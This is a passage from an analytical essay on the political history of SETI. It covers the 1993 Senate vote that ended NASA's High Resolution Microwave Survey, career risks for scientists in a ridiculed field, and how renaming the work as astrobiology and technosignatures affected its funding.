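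Gary Coulter, the program manager, thought Bryan was not "fighting fairly". He said that every opponent he had known who heard the scientists out had become at least neutral. But the opponents who agreed to a meeting, including Proxmire, were presumably the ones most open to persuasion.

Public interest did not make up for this. Three days before the vote, Sagan had explained the search in a cover story for *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. Readers may have enjoyed the article, but very few can have called a senator about a line in the NASA budget before the vote.

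House and Senate negotiators agreed on a joint version of the bill on 1 October. According to AIP's *Conference Report Language on NASA* (1993), they kept $1 million for HRMS, which NASA could use only to shut the program down. Five days later the House rejected the agreement by 305 to 123, but only because it did not end another NASA project, the Advanced Solid Rocket Motor. The delay did not help SETI, and Billingham spent the next six months winding down contracts and breaking up his team. Private donors later paid to continue the search of nearby stars.

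### What else worked against SETI

Garber thinks ridicule was only part of the reason for the cancellation. He first points to the program's shortage of contractors, which came partly from its small budget and partly from the staff's habit of building their own equipment. As a result, the program had few contractors to lobby for it, and members of Congress had few jobs in their districts to protect.

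He also cites the deficit as a cause. In 1993, Congress and the new Clinton administration were looking for things to cut. Saving $12 million would make no visible difference to the deficit, but $100 million over ten years sounded like a lot of money, especially if someone described the program as a hunt for little green men, so the ridicule and the cost objection reinforced each other.

NASA was also in a weak position that autumn. It had just fought for the space station and the rocket motor, and the Hubble Space Telescope still had a faulty mirror. The negotiators' report also lists the recent loss of Mars Observer, a spacecraft on its way to Mars. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, and Huntress both supported SETI in public, but they could not push very hard for it because the space station came first if they had to ask a senator for a favor.

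SETI's own managers may be partly to blame. Linda Billings, who had worked for the program as a contractor at NASA headquarters, told Garber that they did not realize how little attention congressional staff could give to one small project, so they saw no need to keep in regular touch with their allies. If she is right, the managers spent a year trying to reach Bryan and too little time talking to senators who might have voted for the program.

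SETI also faced serious opposition unrelated to the giggle factor. Kevin Kelly, the Senate staffer who liked SETI's educational side, called it a narrow project supported only by the elite group who worked on it. He also thought that ground-based astronomy was not NASA's main job. Garber answers that NASA is better suited than any other agency to look for extraterrestrial intelligence. This is true but does not quite meet the objection, since Kelly could have replied that no agency had to do it.

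### How much did the ridicule matter?

SETI was as easy to ridicule in 1990 as in 1993. Politicians had mocked it since 1978, and in those years it lost its funding, regained it, and grew to several times its earlier size. Ridicule alone therefore cannot explain why the program survived one year and ended in another. The changes by September 1993 were mostly those on Garber's list, along with Garn's retirement and an opponent who refused to discuss the program.

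In 1992 a few supporters on a subcommittee could rescue HRMS because they knew the program and controlled the draft. In 1993 the decision went to the whole Senate, where most members had probably never thought about it. Jokes should work best on people who have no strong opinion, no constituents who care and very little time, because "Martians" may be the only thing they remember about the item.

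Other Senate votes from the same two weeks help distinguish between the explanations. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) describes how Mikulski saved the space station on 21 September with the same kind of tabling motion that failed for HRMS the next day. Senators used the motion twice more, for the rocket motor and for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* records the collider vote.

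| Project | Senate vote | To protect it | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 21 September | 59 | 40 |
| Advanced Solid Rocket Motor | 22 September | 53 | 47 |
| HRMS | 22 September | 23 | 77 |
| Super Collider | 30 September | 57 | 42 |

HRMS was by far the cheapest of the four projects and drew by far the most votes against it. Its $12.3 million was about one seven-thousandth of the $87 billion bill. At least 36 senators voted to protect the space station, which was to get around $2 billion that year, and then voted against HRMS a day later. The deficit cannot have been the main reason for those 36, or they would have voted to cut the station first. The deficit may have been reason enough for someone like Sam Nunn of Georgia, who voted against all four projects.

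The deficit explains why Congress was cutting spending, but not why so many senators chose the SETI program. Its lack of contractors is a better explanation, since the three larger projects employed a lot of people. But NASA had many other small research programs without powerful contractors, including exobiology grants that concerned alien life, though mostly microbes. Members of Congress did not single those out almost every year, as they did SETI. Small programs usually survive because nobody notices them, but people laughed at SETI, and that drew attention to it.

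The most likely explanation is that ridicule made SETI a target and its lack of contractors made it politically safe to cut. The votes can't prove this, because the table includes no program that was inexpensive and lacked supporters but was hard to ridicule. On 23 September, the day after his SETI amendment succeeded, Bryan proposed ending federal price supports for wool and mohair, and the Senate again refused to table his amendment. He was clearly willing to target small programs that had nothing to do with extraterrestrial life. This weakens the case for ridicule somewhat, although mohair subsidies can also be ridiculed.

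### The Super Collider

The Super Collider shows that Congress could end a large scientific project without ridiculing it. Physicists wanted to collide protons at very high speed in an underground loop and study the results. The House first voted to cancel the project in June 1992, by 232 to 181, when its estimated cost was $8.3 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992), the measure's sponsor, Dennis Eckart of Ohio, argued about money, telling colleagues who had supported a balanced-budget amendment the week before that they now had a chance "to put our votes where our voices were".

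The project survived that attempt, and in June 1993 the House voted against it again. The Senate's appropriations committee then voted 29 to 0 to approve $640 million for it, and the full Senate voted to keep it on 30 September. AIP expected a major confrontation between the two chambers, and the House won. *House of Representatives*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the government had by then spent about $2 billion of a projected $11 billion and dug 11 miles of a 54-mile tunnel.

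The Super Collider was cancelled without being ridiculed, so SETI might also have lost its funding in 1993 without ridicule. The collider also had contractors and a determined state delegation behind it, which shows that such support does not guarantee a program's survival. But Garber notes that physicists disagreed about the collider and that it was seriously mismanaged, while SETI was well run. More importantly, ending the collider saved billions of dollars. Ending HRMS saved very little by comparison, so ridicule is more likely to have played a part in its cancellation.

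### Asteroid defense outlived the jokes

Astronomers who wanted to search for asteroids that might hit Earth also used to complain about the giggle factor. Their subject sounded like a disaster film, and proposals to deflect asteroids with nuclear weapons made the problem worse. In July 1994, more than twenty fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. They left dark marks, some larger than Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes.

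Government support grew over the following years. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across within ten years. In 2005 Congress told it to look for objects as small as 140 meters. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft called DART deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

The comet probably deserves some of the credit, but Congress had already asked NASA to study the danger in 1990, four years before the impacts. Asteroid research was also respectable before the threat of an impact was taken seriously. The October 1993 agreement that left HRMS with $1 million to shut down also provided $66.2 million, more than five times what Bryan had just cut from SETI, for the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous, a mission to study an asteroid up close.

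Asteroid defense also had advantages that SETI lacked. Everyone agreed that asteroids existed and had hit Earth before, so skeptics could argue only about how often impacts happened and what to do about them. The comet then gave Congress a recent example of an impact on another planet. Supporters of asteroid defense could also promise voters protection, while SETI could offer only an answer to whether intelligent life exists elsewhere, which might not come in their lifetimes.

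## Career risk for scientists in a ridiculed field

Very few young scientists have made a career of SETI. The evidence that ridicule drove them away is weaker than it looks, although it is the obvious explanation and the one many people in the field give. A career in SETI could also fail for reasons unrelated to ridicule.

### Four separate risks

A scientist who enters a ridiculed field may face stigma, where colleagues think less of her because of her subject, however good her work is. Stigma can also leave her without grants, a post or publishable results, but these problems can occur without it. An agency may think the subject is somebody else's job, just as Kevin Kelly thought ground-based astronomy was not NASA's job. University departments tend to hire people who can teach the courses they already offer. A search that finds nothing may leave a researcher with little to write about,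 even if her colleagues admire her.

Ridicule and lack of funding are separate problems for SETI researchers. A researcher without a grant would still have no salary if astronomers stopped joking about the field, and a rich donor could pay that salary without changing astronomers' opinions.

A hypothetical example shows how much a lack of publishable results alone can harm a career. Suppose a young researcher completes two searches a year for six years and then applies for a permanent post. Journals in one field accept only detections, while journals in another accept every sound search, whatever it finds.

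| Chance that one search finds something (invented) | Average papers, detections only | Chance of no papers, detections only | Papers if journals accept every search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 89% | 12 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 28% | 12 |

The third column gives the chance that twelve searches all find nothing, which is 0.99 or 0.9 to the twelfth power. Even if one search in ten succeeds, more than a quarter of equally good researchers will have no detection to show a hiring committee after twelve searches. Detecting alien life would make a researcher's career overnight, but who makes the detection would depend largely on luck.

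SETI is closer to the field with twelve papers than its critics assume. On a podcast published by Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Penn State astronomer Jason Wright described his response to people who tell him there is nothing to find: "I'll put some pretty good upper limits on that". He meant that if he detects no signals, he can still calculate the most common they could be. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) also gives astronomers a mathematical way to judge how useful a search for life would be.

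A SETI researcher can publish but may not find many readers. Wright (2019) reports in *Searches for Technosignatures* that a bibliography of the whole field contains fewer than 2,000 works, of which only 66 have more than 20 citations.

### Doctorates, posts and money

Wright's paper also has the best figures on careers. He wrote it, with 126 endorsers, to persuade the next decadal survey to recommend funding for SETI, so he had a reason to make the field's situation look bad. But he names the holder of every doctorate he counts, so anyone can check the list.

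By 2019, only five people in the United States had ever earned a doctorate in the physical sciences with a dissertation mainly about SETI. Two of them were still astronomers: Andrew Howard at Caltech and Andrew Siemion, who directed Breakthrough Listen. The astronomer Jason Wright knew of only two regular graduate courses in SETI, his own at Penn State and one at UCLA. By then, students could earn a doctorate in astrobiology at Penn State or the University of Washington.

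The five doctorates date from 1998, 2002, 2006, 2012 and 2013. Nobody finished one while NASA had a SETI program, so the cancellation cannot be the whole reason for the shortage. The NASA centers that ran the program do not award doctorates.

Four of the five studied under Paul Horowitz of Harvard. If fear of ridicule had been the main thing keeping students away, one professor should not have been able to find four of them. The figures suggest a shortage of supervisors instead. But Wright's count can't rule out that ridicule discouraged other professors from offering such projects.

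It is also hard to say whether a SETI doctorate hurt the careers of the people who earned one. Three of the five left astronomy, but many people with doctorates in ordinary astronomy also leave, and five people are too few for a comparison.

Wright found nine federal grants for SETI searches between 1993 and 2019, four from NASA and five from the National Science Foundation, worth $4.7 million in total. The earliest began in 2001, and funding from then on averaged about $260,000 a year, which he estimates would pay for one or two full-time people. For part of that time, NASA's calls for proposals explicitly excluded SETI.

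Wright calls most people in the field "hobbyists", who have to earn their living from other work and write papers in their spare time about searches they might do if they had funding. Wright also studies stars and their planets, and Sofia Sheikh, a Penn State graduate student when Eos interviewed her, also worked on pulsars. Dividing one's time like this is a sensible way to protect a career, but it leaves very few people working on SETI full time.

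The situation has improved somewhat since Wright's count. Penn State founded an Extraterrestrial Intelligence Center in 2020, which the radio station WHYY's *‘All or nothing’* describes as one of a handful of such academic programs in the country. Wright, who runs it, told Eos that he wanted to create a curriculum and textbooks so that people would stop "re-inventing the same ideas over and over again". That repetition comes from a lack of training, so respect from other astronomers would not fix it.

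### What scientists say about their own careers

Personal accounts can show how a risk felt, but nearly all of them come from people who stayed. A student who gave up SETI because her supervisor laughed at it probably became an expert on something else, so journalists don't interview her about SETI.

Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester who stayed in the field, writes in his Aeon essay *Alien life is no joke* that the giggle factor hindered scientists for decades, and he blames UFO culture for it. He mostly describes damage to NASA's budget and does not name anyone whose career suffered. In 2019 NASA awarded him and his colleagues its first grant to look for signs of technology in the atmospheres of distant planets. He ends by declaring the giggle factor "finally history", which seems premature because he also writes that NASA has made only a handful of technosignature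 grants.

Jill Tarter, who has been searching for extraterrestrial intelligence for more than forty years, told WHYY that in most sciences a little more work brings a little more knowledge, but in SETI "It's either an all or a nothing." Young researchers would face this problem even if all their colleagues respected them.

Sheikh came to SETI by accident. She was looking for a new research mentor when she read on Reddit that someone was giving $100 million to the search, and that the scientist in charge was at Berkeley, where her own mentor could introduce her. Her story fits Wright's figures well, because money and a supervisor drew her in. She worried about the age of the field's researchers. "You can't have a field where everyone is a senior or emeritus professor," she told Eos.

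Futurism, a technology news site, made a much stronger claim, that stigma "could be pushing some of the sharpest minds out of the field". It attributed this to scientists who had spoken to another magazine, Undark, but Undark's article, *The Pitfalls of Searching for Alien Life*, does not support it. Undark's reporter interviewed four people, none of whom described anyone leaving. She wrote that the threat of looking like a kook can loom large for young researchers, but she did not quote any.

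Two of her four interviewees, the NASA physicist Silvano Colombano and the retired psychologist Don Donderi, said that scientists avoid the subject. Donderi, who teaches a course on UFOs, said that many academics "won't touch it with a 10-foot pole". But Richard Bower, a cosmologist at Durham University, said he was "really surprised they get blowback". He simulates parallel universes, which are at least as speculative as aliens, and nobody had ever given him trouble for it. His experience suggests that scientists do not mind speculation as such. The fourth interviewee, Avi Loeb, had become famous for suggesting that an object from another solar system might be an alien craft.

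Donderi's own career shows that a scientist with a secure job can still struggle to get funding for a ridiculed subject. He already had tenure, which protected his post, when he began writing about the paranormal in the 1970s, and McGill University kept promoting him. But he failed to get a grant to study UFO sightings in northern Quebec, and after he retired his department declined his offer of a free seminar on UFOs and alien abductions. His subject was further from ordinary science than SETI is, however, and plenty of grant applications fail for mundane reasons.

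### What surveys of scientists measured

Surveys can avoid hearing only from people who stayed in the field, if enough people answer. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) emailed researchers in 2024 to ask whether they agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. The question about basic life received replies from 521 of 1,176 astrobiologists and 534 of 1,397 other scientists. The team asked only astrobiologists about complex and intelligent life.

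In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about two announcements from 2025. One was that the distant planet K2-18b may have a gas that living things can produce, and the other was that NASA had found a potential biosignature in a Martian rock.

| Respondents | Statement | Response rate | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
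| Astrobiologists, 2024 | Basic alien life is likely to exist | about 44% | 86.6% |
| Other scientists, 2024 | Basic alien life is likely to exist | 38% | 88.4% |
| Astrobiologists, 2024 | Complex alien life is likely to exist | 37% | 67.4% |
| Astrobiologists, 2024 | Intelligent alien life is likely to exist | 38% | 58.2% |
| Astrobiologists, April–May 2025 | Scientists have probably found life on K2-18b | 39% | 6.6% |
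| Astrobiologists, September–October 2025 | Scientists have probably found ancient life in the Martian rock | 33% | 15.1% |

These are good response rates for an email survey. The 2024 results suggest that astrobiologists are no more likely than other scientists to believe in alien life, and that more than half of astrobiologists think intelligent aliens probably exist.

However, the 2024 statements are very easy to agree with. In an article for The Conversation, Vickers imagines someone who thinks the universe has 100 billion billion habitable worlds and that life starts on only one in a billion billion of them. She should still agree that alien life is likely, because it would exist on about 100 worlds. But the universe has more than 100 billion galaxies, so there would be at most one inhabited world per billion galaxies, and she would be right to call any search a waste of time.

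Scientists can doubt that aliens exist without feeling contempt for people who look for them. David Kipping, a Columbia University astronomer, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Find Alien Civilizations?* (2026) that it is rational to believe we may be alone, but he was also one of the 126 people who endorsed Wright's appeal for SETI funding.

The social scientist Marissa Yingling, the historian Charlton Yingling and the education researcher Bethany Bell came closer to measuring career risk, though their subject was unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP), the newer official name for UFOs. In 2022 they sent a survey to 39,984 professors in 14 disciplines at 144 American universities. According to the publisher's press release, in Scimex's *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things in the sky?*, 1,460 responded, or 4 percent. Of the respondents, 4 percent had done research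 related to UAP and 36 percent had some interest in doing so. Forty-three percent said they would be more likely to do it if a reputable scholar in their discipline did so first, and 55 percent said they would be if they had funding.

More of these academics wanted funding than wanted a respectable colleague to go first. The gap is modest, and respondents could say yes to both, but it suggests that a shortage of grants held people back at least as much as fear for their reputations did.

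The survey's weakness is that 96 percent of the professors who received it did not take part. Smith, in *Scientists Are As Bewildered About Unidentified Aerial Phenomena As the Rest of Us*, points out that people interested in UAP were probably more likely to answer. If nobody else was interested, the 524 interested professors would be only 1.3 percent of those who received the survey. Some recipients were hostile. One professor called the email "insulting", and another replied, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck," according to the University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange Sightings* (2023). Bell told the university she joined the project partly to help bring a taboo topic into intellectual life, so the team was not neutral about the stigma either.

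### Do scientists overestimate their colleagues' scorn?

Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases in which most people privately reject an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold it. SETI could be such a case. Astronomers might respect the work themselves but avoid it because they expect everyone else to laugh at it.

The surveys cannot show whether scientists overestimate their colleagues' scorn for SETI research. The 2024 and 2025 surveys of astrobiologists covered opinions about aliens, not about colleagues, and the UAP survey included too few skeptics to show what most professors think. Researchers could test this by asking the same scientists how they would judge a colleague who worked on SETI and how they think their colleagues would judge that person. If the guesses were consistently harsher than the colleagues' own answers, scientists would be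 overestimating the scorn.

The field shows a small sign of exaggerating its history. Wright writes that Senator Proxmire's Golden Fleece award ended NASA's SETI program, and Frank also conflates the award with the loss of funding, which came more than three years later. Students who learn this version will think that one senator's joke was enough to stop the work.

But even a young scientist who knew exactly how few of her colleagues were hostile could be right to worry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one astronomer in ten looks down on SETI and that a hiring committee has six astronomers. The chance that at least one of them is hostile is 47 percent. In a crowded job market, one member calling an applicant's work silly may be enough to get her dropped from the list.

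### Avi Loeb and the price of bold claims

Loeb chaired Harvard's astronomy department in 2018, when he and Shmuel Bialy, a postdoctoral fellow, published a paper on 'Oumuamua. A telescope in Hawaii had discovered this object from another solar system the year before. Loeb and Bialy suggested that it might be a lightsail, a thin sheet that light pushes through space, and mentioned the "more exotic" possibility that aliens had deliberately sent it toward Earth.

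Some astrophysicists responded harshly. Paul Sutter tweeted that the paper's authors "insult honest scientific inquiry to even suggest it", and Ethan Siegel called the paper sensationalist. Loeb told Undark that many discoveries began as theories that other scientists dismissed, and that shutting down new ideas makes science less efficient. He has also said that other scientists bully people who propose looking for technosignatures.

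Tarter, who has spent much of her life looking for extraterrestrial intelligence, disagreed with Loeb. According to a Big Think writer who is very hostile to Loeb, she thought it unfair of him to portray scientists as cowards for preferring testable natural explanations that fit the data. A scientist writing in Nautilus complained that a press article had repeated Loeb's charge of closed-mindedness without quoting any of the hundreds of other experts.

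A broader criticism of Loeb is that bold claims that fail make later ones easier to ridicule. This argument resurfaced in 2025 over 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the solar system. Within weeks of its discovery that July, Loeb and two co-authors posted a paper raising the possibility that it was alien technology. They described their analysis as largely a pedagogical exercise, but most people who saw the headlines probably never heard that. In November, NASA said that the object was a comet.

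Loeb's experience is poor evidence that astronomy punishes bold ideas. A leading journal approved the 'Oumuamua paper within days, and he says almost all his colleagues reacted favorably. Bialy's experience would be better evidence, since he did not yet have a permanent post, but Undark did not quote him. Still, Sutter's tweet condemned Loeb and Bialy for raising the possibility at all, and a graduate student who read it could reasonably have decided to study something safer.

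Both sides may therefore be partly right about the stigma, but they do not face the same risks. A tenured professor who makes a claim about alien spacecraft gets the attention, but if the claim makes the subject look foolish, students who have not found jobs yet are most at risk.

The charge of closed-mindedness is easier to check. The 2025 surveys used the same method as the 2024 ones, whose votes were anonymous, so respondents had little reason to hide their real opinions. In 2025, 65 percent disagreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, which suggests that they found the evidence weak. The share who strongly disagreed was 35 percent for K2-18b but only 11 percent for the Martian rock. People who rejected every such claim by reflex would not have answered this way. However, both announcements were about simple life, and scientists may be less open-minded about alien technology.

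## What a change of name or framing can do

Between 1974 and 1992, the staff of NASA's search for alien signals called their subject interstellar communication, then SETI, then the Microwave Observing Project and finally the High Resolution Microwave Survey (HRMS). Congress ended the program a year after the last change. But exobiology grew quickly after NASA adopted the word "astrobiology" in 1995, and since 2018 SETI researchers have won back a little federal support by calling their subject the search for technosignatures. New names alone cannot explain such different results.

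### Relabeling, reframing and rescoping

A field's framing consists of its name, question and scope, and a field can change one of these without changing the others. Relabeling gives the same work a new name. Reframing presents the same work as the answer to a different question. Rescoping brings new work and people under the existing name.

Suppose a team counts frogs in ponds. If it starts calling itself an amphibian survey, it has relabeled itself. If it presents the same counts as a measure of water pollution, it has reframed them. If it hires chemists to test the water, it has rescoped its work.

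An outsider can usually tell whether a program has been relabeled, reframed or rescoped by comparing its staff, equipment and budget before and after the change. A relabeled program keeps the same political supporters and opponents once people learn what the new name refers to. Reframing can attract people who care about the new question, if the work helps to answer it. Rescoping costs the most because the extra work needs funding, but it gives the people who do that work a reason to defend the field.

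### The names of NASA's SETI program

NASA's staff made their first name change for accuracy. Rudolph Pesek of the Czech Academy of Sciences had introduced the abbreviation CETI, for communication with extraterrestrial intelligence, in 1965. Billingham recalls in Vakoch's collection that at a workshop in December 1975, John Wolfe, his deputy at Ames, proposed replacing "communication" with "search". "Communication" suggests an exchange, and the group planned only to listen for the time being.

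In the mid-1980s, while engineers developed the equipment, the formal title of NASA's SETI program became the Microwave Observing Project. The new title did not mention extraterrestrials, but NASA did not hide that the program was searching for them. The program plan of March 1987 included a section on the close link between SETI and exobiology.

The 1992 change was openly political. That September, the Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Peers Into Space To Search for Signs Of Other Civilizations* reported that the name SETI was unpopular in Congress, where critics called the work irrational. John Rummel, the program scientist at headquarters, said the staff would hate to lose the results of everything NASA had already paid for, so they were presenting the search in "a broader context".

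The search for signals was to be only one part of a broader effort to find nearby planetary systems and conditions that favor life. Tarter said this might change the list of target stars. The project had picked Sun-like stars as the most likely to have habitable planets, but it could now add smaller stars that might have only giant planets like Jupiter. The staff were also asking conventional radio astronomers how they might use the new equipment.

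Very little of this had happened when observations began. The Arecibo telescope started with one of 24 Sun-like stars. Tarter and Gulkis, in *The NASA High Resolution Microwave Survey*, told other astronomers that the survey was looking for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence. Coulter, Klein and colleagues were just as frank in titling their paper *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Universe*, although their program now belonged to a division that studied planets.

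Engineers had designed the HRMS equipment to detect signals as narrow as one hertz, far narrower than any known natural source produces, which made it an odd tool for finding planets. Ronald Ekers, who directed Australia's national radio telescopes, still expected discoveries from it because nobody had observed the sky that way before. But HRMS was mostly SETI under a new name, and the staff had barely begun to act on the reframing.

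The new name was unlikely to hide the program's purpose. Even the Christian Science Monitor, which was sympathetic to the search, opened its report by telling readers that HRMS was SETI under another name. NASA then launched the survey on Columbus Day with speeches and invited the press. Much of the public's interest came from the prospect of finding aliens, so the staff could not publicize the program without reminding people what it was for. Senator Bryan still talked about Martians, although his 1993 amendment used the official name.

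This does not prove that the name was useless. But the senators who rescued the program in 1992 already knew it well, so they hardly needed a new name to understand what they were protecting.

Accounts differ on who chose that name. Billingham writes that NASA changed it by order of Congress. Garber describes NASA restructuring the program under political pressure, and a later article in The Christian Science Monitor says that NASA renamed it to counter ridicule from critics in Congress. Billingham ran the SETI office at Ames and wrote his account eight years later. Rummel worked at headquarters and spoke at the time, but he explained why the staff wanted the change without saying who authorized it.

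Both versions could be true if a friendly congressional committee told NASA to find the program a safer name. The change would then have been less of a trick, since some members of Congress had asked for it.

### From exobiology to astrobiology

Dick and Strick trace NASA's use of "astrobiology" to a weekend meeting at Ames on 26 and 27 March 1995. Managers there presented a plan called "Life in the Universe". Huntress, NASA's head of space science, disliked the phrase and suggested "astrobiology" instead.

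The NASA Astrobiology Institute's *NAI History* also gives the date as March 1995, but describes a meeting about increasing the role of biology in space exploration. Dick and Strick write that officials had come to decide how Ames should hand its science programs over to other centers. The institute had an obvious reason to prefer the gentler version in its official history.

Huntress used the word "astrobiology" in a letter to colleagues on 30 May, and it first appeared in a published NASA document in the 1996 strategic plan. That plan defined astrobiology as the study of the living universe and gave it three subjects: the origin and distribution of life, the role of gravity in living things, and Earth's atmosphere and ecosystems. NASA already had a program for each of them, so at first the new name largely covered existing work.

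The scope widened as scientists and managers worked out what the heading should cover. In 1997 Donald DeVincenzi, who headed space sciences at Ames, remarked that "Everybody's got their own definition", but Dick and Strick describe several clear additions:

| Subject | NASA's exobiology | Astrobiology |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | The core of the field | Still the core, but studied together with the planet where it happened |
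| Planets | Little attention to how they form | Their formation and evolution, as far as these affect habitability |
| Later evolution | Funding stopped at the earliest ecosystems, about 3.5 billion years ago | Higher forms of life and whole ecosystems |
| Gravity; Earth's atmosphere and ecosystems | Separate NASA programs | Included as part of the study of life |

Lynn Harper, one of astrobiology's main planners at Ames, said that exobiologists had always seen the relevance of Earth science and the life sciences but had not developed those fields within their program. Astrobiology also drew in new people. Its first workshop, in September 1996, brought together 23 physicists and astronomers, 37 Earth and planetary scientists and 38 life scientists.

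The money came more slowly. An office at NASA headquarters that developed new concepts made one of the earliest contributions, about $100,000, while the existing exobiology program had $8.4 million in 1997. By 2002 NASA was spending nearly $50 million a year on astrobiology, though not all of that was for new work.

According to Cowing (2006), in *Saving Astrobiology at NASA (Part 1) Origins*, many long-time exobiologists saw a "buzzword exercise" that would change only the name of the office where they sent their grant applications. Cowing, a biologist turned journalist who had joined many of the planning discussions, disagreed. He remembered geneticists talking with astrophysicists, and people saying they had never before had a chance to discuss these questions outside their own profession.

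Cowing was defending astrobiology against budget cuts when he wrote this, and lively conversations are weak evidence of new research. He also admits that some participants just wanted a better-funded exobiology program.

The opposition to astrobiology is better evidence that it was more than a new name for exobiology, since its critics would have had little reason to fight a change of name. The head of NASA's life sciences office opposed astrobiology at first because he saw it as a competitor for his own programs, and Earth science officials reacted similarly. Cowing adds that when outside scientists reviewed the first astrobiology roadmap, some complained that it strayed into subjects their disciplines already covered, and a later version was narrower.

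But the skeptics' view is easy to understand. The exobiology grant program continued to fund about a hundred projects a year and still had its old name in 2019, so an exobiologist who kept applying to it could easily have thought that only the field's name had changed.

Astrobiology's wider scope did not make its funding secure, either. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2007 proposed cutting that funding by half, and Cowing reports that Michael Griffin, by then NASA's administrator, complained that the field lacked content.

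### From SETI to technosignatures

Tarter coined the word "technosignature" in 2007, on the model of "biosignature". Wright says Tarter wanted to clear up confusion about the term "SETI". Some people at NASA and elsewhere thought it meant the whole search for alien technology, while others thought it meant one way of searching with radio telescopes, or the SETI Institute in California. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, adds that Tarter wanted to place the search under the same "umbrella" as the rest of astrobiology.

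She also argued on grounds of accuracy, much as Wolfe did in 1975. Nextgov reports that in January 2018 she told a National Academy of Sciences committee that SETI researchers cannot define intelligence or detect it from a distance. They look for technology and treat it as a sign of intelligence.

For researchers this was mostly relabeling, since they generally use the two terms for the same work. Wright calls it an exaggeration to say, as some people do, that the field changed direction when it changed its vocabulary. By the early 1960s, scientists had already suggested looking for laser signals, waste heat from alien technology, and probes in our own solar system. He thinks later searches were narrow because of a shortage of money rather than a lack of imagination.

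The new word also allowed NASA officials who had thought of SETI as a canceled radio project to treat it as another way to answer astrobiology's question of whether life exists elsewhere.

The word "technosignatures" made little visible difference in Washington for eleven years. Then, in the spring of 2018, a House bill recommended spending $10 million a year for two years on the "search for technosignatures, such as radio transmissions". SETI researchers told Nextgov that the provision came from Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, and that he had worked on the wording with the SETI Institute. Smith's office did not confirm that the idea was his.

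Sources differ on which bill contained the 2018 language. Nextgov describes a bill that could only recommend spending, while Wright's 2019 paper refers to the House version of NASA's appropriations bill. His later paper mentions draft language in both kinds of bill. The 2018 language did not become law.

The possible requirement still led NASA to hold a workshop on technosignatures that September, because the agency had little expertise of its own. Michael New, a senior research official, told the participants that in his personal view people at NASA strongly associated "SETI" with HRMS and radio searches. He said the word "technosignatures" was "freighted with less history" and "doesn't provoke as many antibodies". NASA afterward removed most of the wording that excluded SETI from its calls for proposals.

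New was describing how his colleagues reacted to a word. He did not claim that it had convinced any of them that a search was more likely to succeed. At a hearing in April 2018, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, objected to cuts in Earth and climate science and complained that Republicans were diverting money to "searching for space aliens". She still used SETI as the example of waste, despite the new vocabulary.

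The timing suggests that the word "technosignatures" helped officials who already wanted to support the search more than it changed minds. It let them avoid the name that people connected with the 1993 cancellation. NASA could have used the term from 2007 but acted only when Congress seemed about to require something. By then, SETI had an ally in charge of a House committee, and astronomers had found thousands of planets around other stars.

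That kind of cover can help, because an official who is persuaded in private may still not want to defend "SETI" to a superior. But the old name was not the only obstacle. NASA's exobiology program continued to exclude radio searches under the new name, even though the House bill had given radio transmissions as its example. The record doesn't support a claim much stronger than Wright's own, that the rebranding "seems to have helped".

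### Is renaming deceptive?

The most serious charge of deception concerns what NASA did after Congress rejected a SETI request of about $3 million for fiscal year 1979. *NASA Flimflams Congress*, Robert Sheaffer's investigation for Reason from about 1981, found that NASA had continued SETI within its exobiology budget without listing "SETI" as a separate item.

Sheaffer used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a program plan dated August 1980. It projected spending of $50.9 million over ten years, compared with about $60 million for the version Congress had turned down.

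An editor at the magazine also telephoned DeVincenzi, who then headed exobiology at NASA and later helped to plan astrobiology. He told her there was "no SETI project", although the program plan's organization chart listed him as SETI program scientist.

Reason is a libertarian magazine and was unsympathetic to federal programs, but Sheaffer did not attack the science, which he thought was technically defensible. DeVincenzi did mention that Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory were doing a little work on how a search might be carried out. That was partly true, since the program was still developing its equipment. But if the magazine reported the call accurately, an official with his title almost certainly understood the question.

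The secrecy may also have hurt SETI. One of Sheaffer's sources worked for Senator Proxmire, who introduced his amendment against the program in the autumn of 1981. Proxmire had scientific objections too, so the article may not have prompted the amendment, but learning that NASA had gone around Congress cannot have made him more favorable to SETI.

A reasonable test for deception is whether the people who pay would feel cheated if they learned what work the name covered. Funding SETI with exobiology money in 1981 fails this test, because Congress had refused to pay for SETI. HRMS mostly passes, since its staff told a newspaper what they were looking for and why they had changed the name. They were less candid when they presented the signal search as one part of a hunt for planets. Almost nothing about the work had changed, but a senator who read the item quickly might have believed them.

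The charge is harder to support for the two later names. NASA's managers argued about the scope of astrobiology in front of hundreds of scientists, many of whom wanted it narrower. Tarter recommended a new name for SETI to a National Academy of Sciences committee whose members knew what she was renaming. The 2018 provision clearly included listening for alien radio signals, as any member of Congress who read all of it would have seen.

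## Evidence a speculative field can work on

George Gaylord Simpson complained in *Science* in February 1964 that exobiology had yet to show that its subject matter existed. He also thought it odd that so many of the people discussing this biological question were not biologists (Simpson 1964). The online encyclopedia daviddarling.info quotes him calling the search a gamble that resembled "a wild spree more than a sober scientific program".

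His position was less extreme than these lines suggest. According to *Life's Solution*, he thought habitable planets were fairly rare and life rarer still, but that the universe was so large that many planets must have life. He objected to scientists using the history of life on Earth, the only example they had, as a guide to what happened elsewhere.

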